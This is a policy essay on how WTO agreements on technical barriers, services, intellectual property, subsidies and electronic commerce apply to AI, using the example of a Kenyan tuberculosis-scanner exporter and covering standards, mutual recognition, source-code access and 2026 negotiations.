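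ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, the policies and procedures through which an organisation develops and uses AI responsibly. An outside body can certify that a company follows it. The certificate covers only procedures, so it doesn't show that the company's scanner detects tuberculosis. A regulator could accept the certificate as evidence of good record-keeping and still demand a clinical trial.

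Unlike the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the TBT Agreement has no list of recognised standards bodies. The TBT Committee instead agreed in 2000 on Six Principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency: outsiders can see proposals and have time to comment.
- Openness: every WTO member may take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no country, region or supplier.
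- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real regulatory and market needs without harming competition or innovation.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development dimension: developing countries get help to participate.

Practice falls short of these principles. Few members from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part in SC 42, so the Kenyan company may have to follow standards that its own country did not help write. Coherence is also difficult because more than one body writes AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which China has more influence than in company-led bodies, had published over 100 AI standards by 2024 and had another 120 in development. If two bodies publish different standards on the same subject, two governments could each follow an international standard and still end up with different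 rules.

Regional bodies also write standards. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing the ones that will help companies comply with the AI Act. They adopt ISO/IEC texts where these suit EU law and otherwise write their own. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) proposed changes to the work the Commission had requested from them two years earlier.

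### Whether a standard can capture fairness

AI standards can be harder to agree on than the size of a plug because they may have to cover fairness, privacy and other social values. Specialists call these socio-technical standards. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, whose chapter *The European Union's AI Act* is sceptical of the law's regulatory architecture, doubt that fundamental rights can be turned into measurable technical standards. Others cited by the WTO staff think it is inappropriate even to seek a common international position on some ethical questions.

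The WTO report contrasts this view with that of Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Martin Ebers, who think the difficulties can be overcome in some contexts. In their view, countries can start with foundational standards on terms and concepts, which are easier to agree on. Standards might also address ethical values if they stick to general principles that many nations already share, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and don't prescribe detailed specifications for every case.

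Judging whether the scanner is fair involves values as well as measurement, because it can have the same error rates in two groups of patients while its positive results are much less reliable in one of them. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of tuberculosis cases in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy people in each. If 100 in every 1,000 people in the first group have the disease, the scanner flags 90 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 50 per cent chance of being ill. If only 10 in every 1,000 have it in the second group, the scanner flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, and the chance is about 8 per cent.

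This scanner will satisfy a regulator who cares about missed cases, but it may not satisfy one who cares about needless treatment and worry, since nearly all the flagged patients in the low-risk group are healthy. A standard could require the manufacturer to publish both figures for every group, calculated in the same way, though it couldn't settle which regulator is right. Each government could then set its own limits, and the company would have to run the tests only once.

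Kerry, Meltzer and Ebers make a good case for shared terms, and their reasoning also supports shared methods of measurement. Smuha and Yeung are right to be doubtful when a standard has to set how much unfairness is acceptable. The proposal for general principles is the weakest part of the reply, because 47 governments have already endorsed such principles and still write different rules.

### Accepting each other's tests

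Countries can also save companies the cost of repeated testing while keeping their different rules. Article 6 of the TBT Agreement requires members to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", if they trust the testing procedures, and encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Nairobi could test the scanner against Japan's 95 per cent threshold, and Japan would accept the result.

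The WTO report cites an estimate by Cernat (2023) that these agreements tend to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent, and the probability that firms export new products to new markets by up to 50 per cent. The estimate is not for AI. Countries are also more likely to sign such agreements with partners whose laboratories they already trust, and Kenya and Japan might have to build that trust first.

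Countries find it harder to trust each other's inspections when products change after certification. For an ordinary X-ray machine, Japan only has to trust Kenyan inspectors to carry out one test properly. For one whose software changes, it would have to trust them to notice each update, decide whether it matters and order a new test if necessary.

An agreement for AI would therefore have to cover supervision after the sale as well as the original certificate. The two governments could, for example, approve the same list of permitted updates in advance. TBT Committee guidelines from 2024 recommend that testing procedures be "adaptive, responsive, and remain relevant", but each pair of governments would still have to decide what that means for a particular product.

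### AI clauses in trade agreements

Some governments have put AI into regional trade agreements and into digital economy agreements, a newer kind of treaty that covers subjects such as electronic payments and digital identities. Da Fonseca Azevedo found five agreements with specific AI provisions as of October 2024:

- Australia and Singapore's digital economy agreement
- the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore
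- the United Kingdom and Singapore's digital economy agreement
- the United Kingdom and New Zealand's free trade agreement
- South Korea and Singapore's digital partnership agreement

Most of these clauses encourage the parties to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy, safe and ethical AI, and few impose firm obligations. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards, the transparency of algorithms and joint testing. None of the five deals with AI's effects on human rights, including privacy.

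Four of the five involve Singapore, and none includes the EU, China or the United States, the three largest regulatory powers. The clauses may help like-minded governments try out joint tests on a small scale, but without those three they can't do much about the differences that trouble exporters most.

More technical forums do bring the big powers together. The TBT Committee held eight thematic sessions in 2025, including one on critical and emerging technologies such as AI and semiconductors, and adopted two decisions to improve notifications, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. A UN working group on AI in vehicles met in March 2026. France presented examples of how vehicles use AI, China proposed additions to a review of the research, and Japan put forward a framework for a reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants broadly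 supported a planned catalogue of risks but asked for changes, including to its treatment of bias.

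## What services and intellectual property rules add, and where the gaps are

The TBT Agreement applies to goods, but much of AI trade consists of services that people use over the internet. GATS governs these services and gives foreign suppliers weaker guarantees, because each government chooses which services to open.

### How GATS reaches AI

The WTO staff see three connections between GATS and AI. Developing an AI system is essentially a computer service, a category that includes writing software and processing data. AI also depends on telecommunications to carry data. Companies use AI to supply other services, such as translation, teaching, banking and health care.

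GATS doesn't mention AI, but that probably matters little. Members generally accept that it covers services delivered electronically, and adjudicators have applied old commitments to new technology. China had promised to open "sound recording distribution services" and later argued that the promise covered only physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body decided in 2009 that it also covered music sold online. By the same reasoning, an old promise to open data processing would probably cover data processing by AI.

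Often, though, a government has made no such promise. National treatment and market access, which rules out quotas on suppliers among other things, apply only to the services listed in a member's schedule of commitments. Governments also make separate commitments for each way of supplying a service, such as across the border or through a local office. A company that sells AI over the internet mainly needs the cross-border commitment.

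Of the 141 schedules (the EU has one), 84 include computer services, but only 53 cover the whole sector. About two-thirds of the commitments on computer services allow cross-border supply without sector-specific limits. Telecommunications appears in 100 schedules, but 67 per cent of the commitments on data transmission either limit cross-border supply or do not cover it. Across all services, members have made commitments in only about a third of subsectors on average, and many of those commitments leave out cross-border supply.

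A government that has made no commitment may still leave its market open, but it can close that market whenever it likes. Many governments restrict these services. On an index from 0 (fully open) to 100, 24 of 133 economies scored 50 or more for computer services, and 58 did so for fixed or mobile telecommunications.

As with goods, even a full right to equal treatment does little to bring countries' rules closer together. The disciplines on domestic regulation, which took effect in February 2024, help a bit more. Seventy-two governments, which account for 92.5 per cent of world services trade, have agreed to apply them to suppliers from all WTO members. The disciplines cover licences, qualifications and technical standards in sectors where a government has made commitments. Under them, governments should publish draft rules in advance, let interested people comment and consider the comments.

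Suppose a government planned to license software that gives legal advice. A foreign supplier could point out that the draft rules require a law degree, which software can't earn. The government might then write a separate test for software, or it might decide that only people should give legal advice. The disciplines make such a decision more transparent, but they don't require different governments to decide the same way.

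### What TRIPS settles and what it leaves open

The TRIPS Agreement treats computer programs as literary works, so a rival may not copy the code of the Kenyan tuberculosis scanner. But copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods, so the rival may write its own program to do the same job.

If a country grants patents on software, TRIPS requires the applicant to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The WTO staff think this could ease the problem of opaque AI "at least to a certain extent". The effect is probably small, because a patent might explain how to build and train the scanner's software but not why the finished product reached a particular diagnosis. The company can also avoid disclosure by keeping the software a trade secret, which TRIPS also protects.

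Whether developers may train AI on protected works without permission is less settled. TRIPS lets governments make exceptions to copyright, but each exception must pass a three-step test:

1. It covers only certain special cases.
2. It doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work.
3. It doesn't unreasonably harm the legitimate interests of the copyright owner.

A publisher could argue that an exception for all AI training, such as Japan's, fails the first two steps. It covers a whole industry, and publishers now sell licences for training, so free copying takes away a normal source of income. A developer could reply that training is a narrow purpose, because the model learns from the text and doesn't offer it to readers. A WTO panel decision from 2000 gives the publisher some support. The panel rejected an American exemption that let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music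 without paying. But no panel has applied the test to AI training, and the answer may depend on how far the model's output competes with the works it learned from.

TRIPS doesn't specify who owns what an AI system produces. Its rules are written for human creators, though they don't stop governments from protecting machine-made work. The same AI-generated drawing could therefore have an owner in one country and be free for anyone to use in another.

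### Whether regulators may read the source code

Trade secrets hinder safety checks when a regulator wants to see a program's source code. China objected to the EU's draft AI Act giving regulators this access, and many companies share the concern. Once code has leaked, its owner can't make it secret again. An official might pass it to a domestic rival, and every extra copy is another target for hackers.

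Some trade agreements therefore protect source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. It makes an exception for a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination by a regulator. The exception would cover an inquiry into a scanner that had missed several cases, but it is less clear whether it would cover a routine check of every scanner before sale.

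Regulators also have a good argument for access to code, because a company can design software to pass a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road. An inspector who could read the code might have discovered this. But road tests first exposed the discrepancy, which suggests that better testing can sometimes replace access to code.

Source code also reveals less about an AI system than about a diesel engine. The scanner's behaviour depends mostly on numerical values learned from its training images. A regulator who received the code without those values or the training data might learn very little. It isn't obvious that a treaty protecting "source code" covers the learned values.

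The AI Act lets an authority demand the source code of a high-risk system only as a last resort, when it needs the code to check compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. The authority must keep the code confidential. This seems a sensible compromise, since it lets officials follow up a suspicion without collecting every company's secrets. But it still requires companies to trust the officials, and a Chinese company may not trust European officials, nor a European company Chinese ones.

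TRIPS requires governments to protect trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices, but it doesn't expressly forbid regulators from asking for source code.

### The same software as a good and as a service

The Kenyan company could sell its tuberculosis software to Japanese hospitals in two ways. It could install the software in a scanner and ship the machine, or keep the software in Nairobi and read the hospitals' X-rays online for a fee. Different trade rules apply to each, even though the patients and the risk of a wrong diagnosis are the same.

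| Question | Software in a scanner | X-rays read from Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Must Japan treat it as well as a Japanese rival? | Yes | Only as far as Japan's schedule promises |
| Must Japan notify the WTO of draft rules that significantly affect trade? | Yes, unless they follow an international standard | No |
| Must Japan base its rules on international standards? | Yes, with exceptions | No comparable duty |
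| Do the WTO's subsidy rules apply? | Yes | No |

The online version could also be classified as more than one kind of service. The company would call it data processing, which many governments have opened to foreign suppliers. Japan might call it medical diagnosis, and governments have made far fewer commitments on health services. If Japan's schedule of commitments covered only data processing, the classification would determine whether the company had any right to equal treatment.

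In an intermediate case, the hospital downloads the software and runs it on its own computer. WTO members have discussed since 1998 whether downloaded software is a good or a service, and they still disagree. The international classification for trademarks treats downloadable software as a good and software that stays on the supplier's server as a service, but WTO members have not adopted this distinction.

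Governments can partly avoid the problem by using the goods procedures for everything. The EU did this when it notified the AI Act to the TBT Committee, although the Act also covers software sold on its own. But another government could regulate online diagnosis without notifying anyone in advance, and the Kenyan company might learn of the rule only after it took effect.

### Subsidies and technology transfer

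The WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods. A member that believes another's subsidy has harmed it can bring a dispute, or charge an extra duty on the subsidised imports if they injure its industry. Neither remedy applies to a subsidised chatbot that customers use online. GATS commits members only to negotiate on subsidies, though its national treatment rule can stop a government from funding only domestic suppliers in a sector listed in its schedule. Many schedules, however, exclude subsidies.

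Even for goods, the agreement mostly covers subsidies that are "specific", meaning limited to certain companies, industries or regions. A grant to build sensors for drones would clearly be specific. A programme that paid half the computing costs of any company developing AI might not be, because hospitals, banks and car makers could all use it. A complaining government could try to show that a few car makers received most of the money in practice, but it would still have to trace the benefit from the software to the cars. Subsidies tied to exports, or to the use of domestic goods over imported ones, automatically count as specific.

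Poorer countries also complain that the WTO's promises on technology transfer have achieved little. TRIPS requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed ones. Canada, the EU, Switzerland and the United States have reported AI programmes under this duty since 2019. Research cited by the WTO staff found implementation uneven and the reports often inadequate. The least-developed countries say some of the reported programmes barely target them. Developed countries reply that private companies own most of the technology, so governments can't simply hand it over. The duty doesn't cover transfers to Kenya, because Kenya isn't classed as least developed.

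### What outside experts would change

The staff acknowledge that services commitments are patchy, that the classification of software is unsettled and that subsidy rules have limits. The ten experts who answered their survey raised further problems, and several proposed remedies.

Kholofelo Kugler, of the University of Lucerne, suggested that governments notify draft AI rules to the WTO's services council, just as they already notify draft rules for goods. This is probably the most useful proposal, because it would address the Kenyan company's lack of warning without first settling what counts as a service. She also suggested a dedicated AI committee or task force, since each existing committee sees only part of a product.

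Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University raised the question of private standards. The TBT Agreement's code of good practice covers standards from "non-governmental" bodies, but WTO members disagree on whether that includes groups of companies. If a few large AI developers wrote a standard that every customer demanded, it could keep out smaller rivals as effectively as a law.

Dan Ciuriak, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, pointed to a gap in the rules on import surges. A government may temporarily restrict imports that seriously injure a domestic industry making similar products. But AI may take over particular tasks, such as bookkeeping, in every industry at once, so no single industry could show the injury. Ciuriak wants the rules to protect against harm to tasks. His diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy would be hard to apply because officials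 would have to separate jobs lost to foreign AI from jobs lost to domestic AI.

Ciuriak and Shin-yi Peng, of National Tsing Hua University, also doubted whether the WTO's general exceptions, written before the digital age, are enough for AI. These exceptions let governments break trade rules for purposes such as protecting health or public morals. Past rulings suggest that the old wording is fairly flexible. In a dispute over Brazilian taxes, a panel accepted that a programme to bridge the "digital divide" was designed to protect public morals. Brazil lost because it couldn't show that the measures were necessary, and newer wording might not have changed the outcome.

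Ciuriak and Susan Aaronson of George Washington University proposed that WTO members revive talks on competition and technology transfer, because AI tends to concentrate profits in a few companies. Johannes Fritz suggested widening the Information Technology Agreement, under which 84 members charge no tariffs on many computer products. Low-income countries outside the agreement charge an average of 9 per cent on such goods, which makes AI hardware more expensive for their companies.

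The experts disagreed about how ambitious the WTO should be. Daniel Trefler, an economist who wrote one of the opinion pieces, wants it to develop and enforce international AI regulations. Ciuriak thinks AI may be "discussions-ready" but not yet "treaty-ready". The staff's conclusion is closer to Ciuriak's. They write that AI "may prompt questions" about how the current rules apply, and they call for more discussion and research without recommending specific rule changes. Their caution is understandable, since they serve 166 governments, but it gives members little guidance on which gap to close first.

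### What became of the new rules

The negotiations on electronic commerce were the most obvious place to fill some of these gaps. Negotiators settled most of the text in July 2024, but it has no rules on source code, data flows or where companies must store data. The United States had withdrawn its support for such rules in October 2023. The text mainly covers things such as electronic signatures, contracts, invoices and payments, so it would make online selling easier but wouldn't settle the harder questions about AI.

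The supporters asked twice in 2025 for the agreement to become part of WTO law but failed to get consensus, according to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they decided to apply it among themselves once 45 members had formally accepted it. They hope to reach 45 by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Switzerland is holding a public consultation until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*.

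The group now has 67 members, including China, the EU and Japan. The United States did not join, although it had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth 2026, *MC14*). Kenya was one of six countries that didn't endorse the plan, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. The agreement creates no rights for non-members, so the Kenyan scanner company couldn't rely on it in Japan.

The legal status of the e-commerce deal is also in dispute. In July 2026, India and Pakistan asked on what basis the group behind it was using WTO staff and institutions without everyone's consent, and the US and Brazil shared their doubts, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the US criticised Okonjo-Iweala for agreeing to receive the members' acceptances, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General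 Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

The Yaoundé conference also failed to renew the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, a promise that members had regularly extended since 1998. The US wanted to extend it until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted only two more years, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026). Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but as of October the General Council, where members meet between conferences, still hadn't restored the moratorium.

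Members never agreed on what the promise covered. Under the narrowest reading, it protected only the signal that carries a file. A middle reading also included products that people once bought in physical form, such as films and software, and the broadest included everything sent electronically. The Kenyan company's downloaded software would have been exempt from duties under the middle reading, but its online X-ray service would have been exempt only under the broadest.

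The lapse will probably have little immediate effect, as the law firm Hogan Lovells also expects. To charge duty on an X-ray reading, a customs office would have to decide what the reading is worth, where it comes from and when it crosses the border. No member charged such duties before the lapse, and 23 members, including the US, have promised not to charge one another.

The quarrel shows that governments disagree about whether missing services commitments are a gap. The WTO staff call them a "lost opportunity". Jose reports that India, South Africa and Türkiye fear a broad, permanent moratorium would weaken limits they deliberately kept in their schedules. Some developing countries want to be able to protect young digital companies until they can compete with foreign ones. Others say that duties would raise costs for every local business that uses foreign software, and Jose cites modelling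 in which those losses outweigh the revenue from the duties.

WTO members have hardly been able to answer the 2025 World Trade Report's call for cooperation on AI with new rules. On 30 November 2026, Okonjo-Iweala said that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Governments can act on Kugler's proposal sooner, because any of them can already voluntarily send its draft rules on AI services to the other members.
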